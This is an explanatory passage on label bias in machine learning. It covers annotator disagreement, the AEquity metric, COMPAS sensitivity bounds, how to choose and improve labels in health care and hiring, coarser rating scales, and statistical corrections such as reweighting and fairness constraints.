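Chew and colleagues tried it on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and explained why. Two months later, the same four judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Their verdicts varied about as much with the judge (a standard deviation of 1.08, measured in log-odds) as with the sentences (0.97), and also varied with the particular pairing of judge and labeller (0.48). If there were one true label and some pairs were just hard, most of the variation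 should have come from the sentences. The researchers conclude that the annotators held stable and different views of what counts as correct. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

This is a useful first step in checking for label bias, because if raters have different but consistent ideas of "hireable", the employer must choose one of them, or define its own, before asking whether the ratings are biased. But the framework analyses disagreement, so it can miss a prejudice that leads raters to agree. The researchers acknowledge that annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as counting the words that two sentences have in common. Their model also has no term for the group of the person being judged, so an employer would have to add one.

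Latent-variable methods estimate each rater's error rates without a reference measure. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proves that this is possible with several imperfect measurements, provided their errors are independent given the true label. Raters who share a prejudice break this condition because they make the same mistakes about the same people.

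### Subgroup learnability

A metric called AEquity seems to avoid the need for better measurements. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues designed it to find biased labels from a small sample (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, 2025). It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's features and then approximately reconstructs them. The procedure for choosing among several possible labels is as follows.

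1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group, and attach every candidate label to each person.
2. For one label, separate the people it marks as high-risk from those it marks as low-risk, and divide each set by group.
3. Train the autoencoder on each subset with increasing numbers of people, and record how large its reconstruction errors are at each sample size.
4. Fit a curve to those errors and use its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, to calculate a value called AEq. This value is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, and a higher one means that the group's records are harder to learn.
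5. Compare the groups' AEq values, repeat for the other labels, and prefer the label with the smallest difference.

The researchers applied this to the labels from the 2019 health audit, using 1,024 patients. Among patients whom total cost marked as high-risk, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Because AEq is logarithmic, this means that learning from one group's records took about 1.4 times as many patients as learning from the other's. The difference was also significant for avoidable cost, but there was no clear difference for active chronic conditions (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The AEquity results therefore supported the same label as the audit. Among low-risk patients, the differences were significant for all three labels, though smallest for chronic conditions.

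This is an impressive match from so few patients, but AEquity uses only the features, the label and group membership, so the argument from the two worlds applies to it. It can't establish bias without also assuming that a fair label would select people from each group whose records are equally hard to learn.

There is no general reason to expect AEq values to show whether a label is biased. Suppose a label is perfectly accurate, but the sick members of group A mostly have one common disease while those of group B have many different ones. Group B's records will be harder to compress, so AEquity will report a difference. Now suppose members of B must be much sicker than members of A to be labeled high-risk, but the records of those selected are about as varied in both groups. The AEq values will be similar despite the bias, because the autoencoder measures how complicated the records are,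 not how ill the patients are.

One of the researchers' results suggests that the metric responds to differences between groups in general, not only to label bias. They applied it to deaths in a large US health survey and found a gap between Black and white participants of 1.00 when the label was death within one year, and 0.60 when it was death within five years. They treat this as a sign of label bias and recommend the five-year label. But death records are among the most accurate labels, so recording errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The groups may instead differ in who dies early and from what causes.

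Gulamali and colleagues accept some of these limits. They write that AEquity cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias and that a distorted label must be replaced with a new gold standard. They did not look for label bias in their chest X-ray data because they had no better labels for comparison. The metric is probably most useful as a low-effort way to choose which labels to check against a reference measure.

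Another clue, how easily the groups can be told apart inside the trained model, is ambiguous in the same way. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately distorted one group's labels, and the groups became easier to tell apart as the distortion grew. But the groups were already partly distinguishable before any distortion, possibly because their images really look different. A developer who sees only the finished model therefore can't tell how much of the separation comes from biased labels.

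### How much label error would overturn a finding

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers assume a certain amount of label error and work out what would follow. This shows how much bias there could be before a conclusion no longer held, but it does not detect bias. Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to the error rates of COMPAS as well as its calibration, again treating only the records for white defendants as incomplete. They write α for the proportion of all white defendants who reoffended without being rearrested.

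This example uses 100 hypothetical white defendants, with numbers chosen to give error rates close to those in the COMPAS data. Police rearrested 40 of them, of whom the tool had rated 21 high-risk and 19 low-risk. Of the other 60, it had rated 14 high-risk and 46 low-risk. The recorded false positive rate is 14/60, or 23%, and the recorded false negative rate is 19/40, or 48%.

Now let α be 5%, so that five of the 60 had in fact reoffended. Their scores are unknown, so we calculate both extremes.

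| | Recorded | All five rated high-risk | All five rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 14/60 = 23% | 9/55 = 16% | 14/55 = 25% |
| False negative rate | 19/40 = 48% | 19/45 = 42% | 24/45 = 53% |

The true rates must lie between the extremes. The false negative rate is higher than recorded unless the tool rated hidden reoffenders as high-risk at least as often as recorded ones, which Fogliato and colleagues think unlikely. ProPublica's journalists, who first analysed these data, found that COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones, so the true disparity could well be larger than they reported. At an α of 12%, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, most arrangements of the hidden offences widened the disparities.

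At an α of 4%, COMPAS could also fail a second, regression-based calibration test if the hidden reoffenders had the most unfavourable scores. More troubling, at 7% it would fail whatever their scores were. Overall accuracy also becomes uncertain. The AUC for white defendants was about 69% on the recorded labels, but at an α of 12% it could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%.

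Newer methods calculate such bounds automatically. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which the user draws a diagram of what causes what, sets a limit on how often the label may be wrong, and adds any other assumptions. Software then searches for the highest and lowest values that a fairness measure could take. The method reproduced the COMPAS bounds exactly. It can also handle several problems at once, which is useful because 61% of the 14 benchmark datasets the researchers examined combined proxy labels, unrepresentative selection and outcomes that the institution's own policies had influenced.

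Small errors in the data could have large effects. One model was trained on the census income data to have equal error rates across groups. If 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing, the gap in its error rates could reach its maximum possible value. Across the datasets, the most robust measure was demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. That is little reason to prefer it, because selection rates don't depend on the label. The most fragile measure was predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group.

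Extra assumptions narrow the bounds but can also make them wrong. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that hidden reoffenders resembled recorded ones in every way that affects the score, the bounds on the false negative rate for COMPAS shrank to a single number, which in the worked example is the recorded 48%. The assumption fails if, for example, people with long criminal records, who tend to have higher scores, are also easier for the police to catch. The researchers advise starting with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones are responsible for the result.

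The user still has to judge whether a label error large enough to overturn a finding is realistic. For medical diagnoses or interview ratings, the user can estimate the error from a validation subset. For crime, victim surveys show how many offences never reach the police but seldom who committed them, so it is hard to judge whether an error affecting 7% of white defendants is realistic.

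## Correcting the bias by measuring a different outcome

A sensitivity analysis shows how misleading a biased label could be but does not correct it. A more direct remedy is to train the model on another outcome or to record the same outcome more carefully. For example, replacing cost with an index that included health removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients in data from the company behind Impact Pro.

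### A procedure for choosing the label

Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they turn a vague idea, such as a patient's "healthcare need", into something a model can predict. They improvised with the data they had, looking for a label that was valid, simple, predictable, portable and affordable. When a candidate didn't meet one of these criteria, they swapped it for another or combined several into one.

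Of these criteria, only validity protects against label bias, and predictability can conflict with validity. Spending is easy to predict partly because it depends on how easily a patient can reach a clinic, which can often be inferred from the model's input features. A team that chooses spending over a measure of health because spending is easier to predict may also be choosing a more biased label.

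A more careful procedure starts by stating the aim of the decision precisely. For a care management programme, "find the patients whose hospital stays extra nursing would prevent" is a better aim than "find the patients with the greatest need", which is too vague. But no record contains that more specific target. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes this problem from label bias. For example, a doctor deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia wants to know how that person would do at home, but even correct records only show how earlier patients did with whatever care they received.

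The next step is to list several outcomes that could serve as the label. For a sales job, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) suggests annual sales, how well the employee works with others, and whether customers enjoy dealing with them. Even loan default can be defined in several ways, because the lender decides how many missed months count. A list makes developers less likely to use the first convenient column in the database as the label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label counts against them even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

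For each candidate, the developer then asks what has to happen before the outcome enters the data, and whether that is equally likely in every group. For the care management programme, the answers might look like this:

| Candidate outcome | What has to happen first | Likely error as a measure of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | The patient gets care | Too low for people who struggle to reach a doctor |
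| Emergency visits and hospital stays | The patient goes to hospital | Partly reflects a lack of routine care |
| Diagnosed conditions | A doctor looks for the illness | Too low for people who see doctors less |
| Routine blood tests | A doctor orders the test | Missing for people whom doctors test less |
| Blood tests for a random sample | The patient agrees to the test | Few cases, and some people refuse |
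| The patient's own account | Somebody asks | Depends on how people describe symptoms |

Measuring an outcome for everyone, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, provides data that would otherwise be missing for people who rarely see a doctor. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point this out about the survey behind the diabetes models, which gave all participants the blood test.

The developer can compare the candidate labels by training one model on each, with the same features, and checking every model against all the outcomes on the list. Judging each model only on its own label is unreliable because Li and colleagues found that the least fair strategy could look like the fairest on biased labels. If two models select different patients, a doctor can read 50 files from each group that only one model selected and judge which patients belong in the programme. A reference measure, even one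 available only for a small validation subset, should carry more weight than agreement among the candidate labels, which may share an error.

### Asking patients instead of radiologists

Sometimes the better label comes from the person the decision is about. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report considerably more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may not reflect all the damage inside it.

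In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, on a 100-point scale. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other image features, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. The data came from 4,172 Americans who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The researchers used 2,877 of them for training and development and the other 1,295 for testing.

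They then measured how much of each pain gap disappeared when they compared patients with the same grade or the same prediction from the network.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain (points) | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Incomes below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| People without a college degree and graduates | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

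The 95% confidence interval for the network's 43% is 33% to 56%, so its improvement over the standard grades is very unlikely to be due to chance. This improvement suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out.

Reports of pain can also be biased, because people differ in tolerance, in mood and in how they fill in a questionnaire. If Black patients reported more pain than others with identical knees, a network that could recognise race from an X-ray might predict more pain for Black patients. It would then appear to explain part of the racial gap in pain without detecting any damage.

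Two checks tested whether the network was relying only on race. First, its predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, which they would not do if it had learned only to recognise race. Second, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn a link between being Black and reporting pain. The retrained network still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grades on average. The experiment can't show whether the extra comes from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients or partly from a learned link with race.

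More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained, and the network accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10% for the grades. It is also unclear how the new measure should be used. When the researchers simulated eligibility for knee replacement using severe pain and the network's measure of severity, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. But the study did not follow the newly eligible patients through surgery, so it does not show whether they would feel better afterward. The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

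### When several labels are defensible

The procedure may leave more than one reasonable candidate. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the result "multi-target multiplicity": models that predict different but equally defensible outcomes select different people. Their approach is to combine the predictions into an index:

score = α₁ × predicted total cost + α₂ × predicted avoidable cost + α₃ × predicted illness

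The weights (α) are zero or more and add up to 1, and the developer puts the predictions on a common scale before combining them. Public agencies already use such scores. A tool in Allegheny County that prioritises homeless people for housing adds up the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and at least four emergency visits within a year.

The weights can decide who gets help. Two hypothetical patients are competing for the last place in a programme, and the index uses only predicted cost and predicted illness. The first patient scores 2.0 for cost and 1.0 for illness, and the second scores 1.0 for cost and 1.8 for illness. The first patient gets the place if cost has a weight above about 44%, and the second gets it otherwise.

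Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to the synthetic copy of the hospital records from the 2019 health audit. Selection depended on the weights for nearly 5% of patients. The researchers also kept a single outcome and varied the model, allowing only models almost as accurate as the best one. Selection then depended on the choice of model for slightly over 2% when the outcome was total cost and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. By the paper's formulas, the first figure is a share of all patients and the other two are shares of selected patients, so the difference may be larger than it appears. Developers may therefore need to give more priority to choosing the label than to tuning the model.

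The Black share of the 3% of patients ranked highest also varied by more than 10 percentage points between the three labels, much as in the original audit. The researchers then had software search for the index weights on the three labels that would produce the highest Black share. The resulting weights were 95% on illness, 5% on total cost and nothing on avoidable cost. This is close to predicting illness alone, so in this case the index added little beyond changing the label to illness.

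An index can help more if the candidate labels are biased in opposite directions. The researchers illustrated this with constructed data in which one label favoured young patients and another favoured old ones, so a group concentrated in middle age ranked low under both. Averaging the two predictions moved that group up the ranking.

A label biased in favour of a disadvantaged group would also raise that group's share of the patients selected, so a higher share doesn't prove that a label is better. It may be more useful to list the patients who are selected under every set of weights. When the simulated programme took the top 10% of patients, these made up more than half of those selected. A hospital could enrol them without deciding which label is best, and ask doctors to review the rest.

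### Getting better ratings from the same people

When the label is a rating, an employer can keep the outcome and improve how people judge it. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score each answer against set criteria. Huffcutt and Roth (1998), in *Racial group differences in employment interview evaluations*, pooled 31 studies and found that white candidates scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than Black candidates in loosely structured interviews and 0.23 higher in highly structured ones. Structured interviews also predict job performance better. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, estimate that their scores have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

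If structure removes error, one would hope to see both a smaller gap and better prediction. However, the prediction studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and the interview gaps come from different employers and applicants. These results don't show how much of the remaining 0.23 gap is bias.

Anchored scales attach a description of behaviour to each score. For an interview question about an angry customer, a 2 might mean "repeats the company's policy" and a 4 "finds out what went wrong and offers a solution". This leaves interviewers less room to score on a general impression. The described behaviour still has to matter for the job.

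Raters also need to apply the descriptions in the same way. In frame-of-reference training, they practise on examples, compare their scores with those of experts, and discuss the differences. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average. Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to the experts' scores, so the training can correct a careless or idiosyncratic rater, but it will also teach raters any prejudice the experts share.

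Mixed panels reduce bias by averaging out interviewers' opposite preferences. Prewett-Livingston, Feild and colleagues (1996), in *Effects of race on interview ratings in a situational panel interview*, found that interviewers on racially balanced panels favoured candidates of their own race. On panels where one race was in the majority, interviewers of both races tended to favour candidates of the majority's race. Adding a single Black interviewer to a white panel may therefore correct the average rating less than it would if that interviewer favoured Black candidates.

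Another option is to hide the identity of the person being rated. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) describes two experiments with grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In one, removing applicants' names halved the gap in average scores between Black and white applicants. In the other, swapping the names on otherwise identical proposals made little or no difference, and nobody has yet explained why the results conflict.

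### Fewer points on the scale

Training raters is impractical when they are customers, but a company can change the question it asks them. *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied a home-services platform in the US and Canada that replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The data cover 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings.

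Under the old system, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities. White workers were between 3.5 and 4 percentage points more likely to get five stars. The Rotman School of Management explains that a lower average reduced the share of revenue a worker kept from later jobs, and that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

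The platform did not announce the change, so customers and workers could not prepare for it. A different mix of people is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though this is still a before-and-after comparison at one company. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* notes that the study covered only male workers and calls for replication.

An earlier study, *Scaling Down Inequality* (Rivera and Tilcsik, 2019), found a similar effect for gender when a North American university changed its student ratings of teachers from a ten-point to a six-point scale. In the most male-dominated subjects, men had received higher ratings than women on the ten-point scale, and the gap largely disappeared on the six-point scale. Rivera and Tilcsik found the same pattern in an experiment in which everyone read the same lecture transcript, with the teacher's gender and the scale varied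 at random. Because the lecture was identical, better teaching could not explain the gap on the ten-point scale. They suggest that a ten out of ten makes people think of brilliance, which they associate more readily with men.

### Whether a coarser scale removes bias or hides it

A gap could close because raters judge people more fairly, or because the new scale no longer captures a prejudice that is still there. A rough estimate of how much the second effect could narrow the gap assumes that customers' impressions of white workers are normally distributed and that 85% of them are good enough for five stars, the platform's overall rate. If customers' impressions of non-white workers are 0.14 standard deviations lower, only 81.5% of their ratings will be five stars, which reproduces the 3.5-point gap.

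Suppose the same customers choose between thumbs up and thumbs down, and 96% of white workers get a thumbs up. With the same prejudice, about 94.5% of non-white workers would get one. The gap shrinks from 3.5 points to about 1.5 because fewer customers are close to the dividing line. Rice Business reports positive rates of 95.9% and 95.4% under the binary system, but doesn't specify whether they come from the platform or from the researchers' experiments. On these assumptions, the position of the line could explain more than half of the improvement.

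The question raters are asked also seems to change how they judge. In online experiments by Botelho and colleagues, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on a five-star scale. When told to consider only whether the work was good or bad, participants with such beliefs rated non-white workers more favourably. They still had five stars to choose from, so a coarser scale can't explain the difference. Rivera and Tilcsik offer a more modest interpretation, that the number of points on a scale affects how much a stereotype influences the ratings, which doesn't mean that anyone stopped believing it.

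For workers' pay, the distinction may not matter, because the platform pays according to the recorded rating. It matters more for a training label, because the binary scale is less sensitive to small differences in quality as well as to small prejudices. If two workers get a thumbs up from 96% and 93% of customers, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 900 ratings of each. If impressions are normally distributed as before, the same workers would get five stars from about 85% and 78% of customers, and about 440 ratings of each would be enough.

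The researchers reply that the detail was mostly illusory, because 85% of ratings were already five stars and customers did not agree on what four stars meant. They suggest organisations wanting more detail ask several specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time and whether the repair held. This would recover some of the lost information and resemble an anchored scale.

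A coarser scale can fail if its cutoff is in the wrong place. In January 2025, partly to reduce the influence of reputation, NIH replaced its nine-point scores for the investigator and the research environment with one binary judgement of whether there are gaps in expertise or resources. Prakash and colleagues used scores from 2014 to 2016 to estimate how this might affect the first stage of review. At that stage, panels had discussed 56.4% of proposals from white applicants and 43.9% of those from Black applicants.

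In the model, the change made almost no difference to the racial disparity if reviewers score all the criteria in parallel, as NIH intends. Under another account of how reviewers reach their scores, the disparity depended on the cut-off. It was largest when "no gaps" meant an old score of 1 or 2 (1 is the best), because most white applicants had received those scores and far fewer Black applicants had. Stricter and more lenient cut-offs gave smaller disparities, but none of the realistic cut-offs changed the disparity much. These are projections from old scores, and reviewers may behave differently with the new form. They still suggest that the home-services platform did well because very few workers of any race were near its new cut-off.

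### Costs and limits

Better labels cost money, which is often why nobody collected them before. A company with a thousand recorded interviews can pay trained raters to score them again, but a hospital can't give every patient a full examination just to train a model. A label that depends on one hospital's special tests may also be unavailable elsewhere. The data scientists in Guerdan's interviews worried about this when they asked whether a label was portable.

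A small number of accurate labels can give a better estimate than a large number of biased ones. For an outcome that affects 10% of a group, 200 accurate labels estimate the rate with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. A million proxy labels have almost no random error but keep all the bias. If that bias is 5 points, the 200 accurate labels are clearly better. If it is 1 point, the developer needs about 900 accurate labels to match the proxy. A model that must estimate risk for many kinds of people needs far more accurate labels.

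Accurate outcomes can take years to measure. An employer that judges recruits by their performance after three years has to train today's model on people it chose three years ago, perhaps for jobs that have since changed. Some recruits will have left before the three years are up, so waiting longer for a label can bring back the problem of missing outcomes.

Serious outcomes also tend to be rare. If one patient in 1,000 dies of a condition within a year, 20,000 patient records contain about 20 deaths, too few to train a detailed model or to compare groups. Developers then turn to a more common, earlier outcome, such as a hospital admission. This new proxy needs the same scrutiny as the old one. So do objective measures such as workers' scanning speeds, because biased managers can lower them.

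Choosing a label is hardest when people disagree about the aim. A finance director may want the care programme to prevent expensive hospital stays, a doctor may want it to reach the sickest patients, and patients may care most about pain. Each aim implies a different label, and a validation subset can't show which is correct, because choosing its reference measure already means choosing an aim. The developer can find out how many patients the disagreement affects by training a model for each aim and comparing the lists of patients they select. Whoever is responsible for the programme should choose between the lists, because if the data team chooses, the decision will probably depend on which column was easiest to predict.

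## Statistical corrections when only the proxy is available

Sometimes nobody can record a better outcome than the proxy. A court that wants to know who reoffends, for example, has only arrests and convictions. In such cases, developers can keep the proxy label and correct the model for the label's error. They cannot determine that error from the data alone, so every correction needs outside information, such as an estimate of how many cases go unrecorded or an assumption about how the groups compare.

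### Known error rates

The simplest correction applies when the developer knows how often the label is wrong in each group. A yes-or-no label has two error rates:

r₁ = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1), the share of true positives that the records miss

r₀ = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0), the share of true negatives that the records show as positive

A positive label comes either from a true positive that the institution recorded or from a true negative that it recorded wrongly, so

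P(Y = 1 | X) = (1 − r₁) × P(Y* = 1 | X) + r₀ × [1 − P(Y* = 1 | X)]

Solving for the true probability gives

P(Y* = 1 | X) = [P(Y = 1 | X) − r₀] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

The developer trains an ordinary model on the proxy label, then corrects each prediction with this formula, using the error rates for that person's group. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of a diagnosis for a patient in group B, and doctors never diagnose healthy people (r₀ = 0) but miss a third of real cases (r₁ = 1/3). The corrected risk is 20% divided by 2/3, or 30%. It would be 20% if the developer assumed that doctors miss no cases, and 40% if the developer assumed that they miss half.

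The formula assumes that, within a group, errors do not depend on the features. Suppose half the sick members of group B see a doctor regularly and a sixth of them are missed, while the other half rarely see one and half of them are missed. Overall, a third of the group's sick members are still missed, so the formula turns every 20% prediction into 30%. But the true risk for patients with a 20% prediction is 24% if they see a doctor regularly and 40% if they rarely do.

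When the assumption holds, the correction never changes how people rank within a group. *How to be fair?* points out that correcting the scores is then equivalent to using a different threshold for each group. A clinic that wants to treat everyone with a true risk above 30% could leave the scores uncorrected and treat members of group B who score above 20%.

High error rates make the method fragile. If the records miss 80% of cases, the formula multiplies every prediction, and any sampling error in it, by five.

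The data put some limits on the error rates. If doctors miss a third of cases and make no false diagnoses, nobody in the group can have more than a 67% chance of a diagnosis. So if a model correctly gives some members a 90% chance of a diagnosis, the miss rate r₁ can't be above 10%. *How to be fair?* uses an invented dataset of 100 people to show how much this reasoning can establish. The last column applies the formula to the women's rates.

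| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label | Women, corrected with r₁ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% | 100% |

If we assume that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to have a positive true outcome, and treat the percentages as exact, we can calculate the error rates from the table. The men's labels contain no errors, and a third of the women with a positive true outcome are labeled negative.

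If we instead assume that men and women have equal true rates overall, no error rates fit the data. 71% of the men and 27% of the women have positive labels. The doctorate row limits the missing share to a third, so the true rate for women is at most 41%.

Developers can also build the correction into training. Wang and colleagues (2021) studied labels whose error rates differ by group. They replaced the usual training penalty with one that equals, on average, the penalty on correct labels. In the diagnosis example, each recorded positive would count as one and a half positives and minus half a negative, so 20 recorded positives and 80 recorded negatives would count as 30 positives and 70 negatives. The researchers corrected fairness constraints in the same way and report that the corrected models were more accurate and fairer. One version of their method requires known error rates, and another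 estimates them.

### Reweighting the training data

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, do without error rates by assuming how the groups compare. They suppose that correct labels would meet some fairness condition, such as equal shares of positives in every group. They also suppose that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the correct ones as their bias allows. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.)

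When the condition is equal shares of positives, it follows that the bias multiplies everyone's odds of a positive label by a factor that is the same throughout a group. The developer can undo it by giving more weight to the disadvantaged group's positive cases and less to its negative ones. To find the weights, the algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. Compare the share of positive predictions in the group with the overall share.
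2. If the group's share is too low, raise the weight on its positive cases and lower the weight on its negative ones.
3. Retrain the model with the new weights.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels, with the right weight on each example, is equivalent to training on the correct labels, except that the mix of people in the data changes slightly.

Reweighting and the error-rate formula can give quite different answers. Reweighting has to multiply the odds by about 1.7 to turn a recorded 20% into 30%, and the same factor turns a recorded 60% into 72%. The formula with r₁ = 1/3 also turns 20% into 30%, but it turns 60% into 90%. The formula is right if doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk. *How to be fair?* shows that the odds change by a constant factor when some of a group's positive cases are absent from the dataset altogether.

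The paper predicts that an older reweighting method will handle people missing from the data better than wrong labels. In its experiments, reweighting did little against wrong labels, as predicted, but it also helped less than expected with missing people. The researchers suspect that the type of model they used, a random forest, may not respond much to weights.

The greater danger is that the groups really differ. If the labels are accurate and group B has a lower share of positives, the algorithm will remove the gap as if it were bias, and the model will overestimate the outcome in group B relative to group A.

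### Fairness constraints as a repair

A fairness constraint makes some statistic equal across groups during training. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when the labels are biased, such a constraint can make a model predict the true outcome more accurately, although developers usually expect it to reduce accuracy.

This invented example uses their assumptions. Each application is either strong or weak. Group A's labels are correct, but managers wrongly recorded half of group B's successes as failures.

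| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| True successes | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded successes | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The best rule is to accept strong applicants from both groups, since two-thirds of them succeed. But only a third of group B's strong applicants are recorded as succeeding, so a model trained without a constraint rejects everyone in group B.

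Now suppose the developer requires equal true positive rates on the recorded labels, a constraint called equal opportunity. A model that rejects everyone in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in group A too. That produces 750 mistakes on the recorded labels, while accepting strong applicants from both groups produces 650. Accepting strong applicants also meets the constraint, because it accepts two-thirds of the recorded successes in each group (400 of 600 in group A and 100 of 150 in group B). Training under the constraint therefore selects the best rule, even though the labels are biased.

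The proof needs several conditions, and they are demanding:

- The best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, so the groups have equal true success rates.
- The errors hit group B's successes at random, whatever the applicants' features.
- Group A's labels are correct, and group A is large enough. With fewer than 600 applicants from group A in the example, rejecting everyone would produce fewer recorded mistakes.
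- The labels are not too noisy, the data are unlimited, and the model can tell the groups apart.

Other constraints recover the best rule less often. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which rules out the best rule in the example. That rule accepts 33% of group A's recorded failures and 44% of group B's, because group B's recorded failures include people who succeeded.

Demographic parity (equal selection rates) works in the example, but it fails if group B's lost successes are missing from the data instead of being recorded as failures. Strong applicants then make up 44% of group B's records and 50% of group A's, so a model with equal selection rates has to accept some weak applicants from B or reject some strong ones from A. *How to be fair?* proves more generally that, if the true rates are equal, demographic parity moves a model towards the right answer when labels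 are wrong but can overshoot when people are missing. In earlier experiments that the paper analyses, one method still worked when people were missing. It measured selection rates on a separate, representative sample, which did not need labels.

Fairness constraints can also make a model less accurate. In one example constructed by Wang and colleagues, group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong, with errors in both directions. Without a constraint, a single model for both groups classifies everyone in A and 83% of B correctly. Requiring equal true positive rates on the recorded labels lowers accuracy to 50% in A and leaves it at 83% in B. Wang and colleagues also report experiments on real datasets in which the same constraint, applied without accounting for label error, left models unable to distinguish positive from negative cases.

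Lending simulations from 2023, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, were similarly discouraging. In one of them, bank clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men, so the records understate women's creditworthiness. The researchers trained models on the biased records under a range of fairness constraints and tested the results against true creditworthiness. Most of the constraints failed, including equal true positive rates. Only demographic parity and leaving gender out of the features worked.

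This result probably differs from Blum and Stangl's because different labels were wrong. The simulated bias lowered every woman's underlying score by about the same amount, so it changed the labels of women near the borderline but not those of the strongest. Something similar would happen in the hiring example if the group B successes missing from the records were all weak applicants. The best rule would then accept every recorded success in group B but only two-thirds of those in group A, which would violate equal opportunity.

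The two remedies that worked also depended on how the researchers built the simulation. Demographic parity worked because a separate threshold for each group can easily undo a uniform shift in scores. The researchers warn that it would work less well against a less regular bias. Leaving out gender worked because the other features were unbiased and did not reveal gender.

In a companion simulation of college admissions, the label was correct but test scores understated one group's skills. Leaving group out of the model reduced accuracy and created unfairness by every measure the researchers used, because the skill level that a given score indicated depended on the applicant's group. Developers therefore need to know whether the error is in the label or the features before they decide whether to leave out group.

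### Several measures of one hidden outcome

A developer with several proxies for the same outcome can combine them in a latent-variable model, which treats the true outcome as a hidden quantity that causes all of them. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) did this for health in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, using measures such as healthcare costs, chronic conditions and hypertension as imperfect indicators of how ill a patient is.

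The method estimates each indicator's correlation with the hidden outcome from the indicators' correlations with one another. Suppose the first indicator has a correlation of 0.48 with the second and 0.40 with the third, and the second and third have a correlation of 0.30. If the hidden outcome is the only thing that links the indicators, each of these correlations is the product of the two indicators' correlations with the outcome. The square of the first indicator's correlation with the outcome is then 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the correlation is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the second indicator and 0.5 for the third.

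Boeschoten and colleagues applied the model to the synthetic records from the 2019 health audit. They jointly estimated how the indicators reflect health and how the previous year's features, including race, predict it. To make predictions, they gave every patient the same value for race, so that patients who differed only in race received the same score.

When the researchers used this last step with cost as the only outcome, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score. With several indicators, most of the gap disappeared. Some of these indicators measured illness directly, so part of the improvement must come from relying less on cost, which is close to changing the label.

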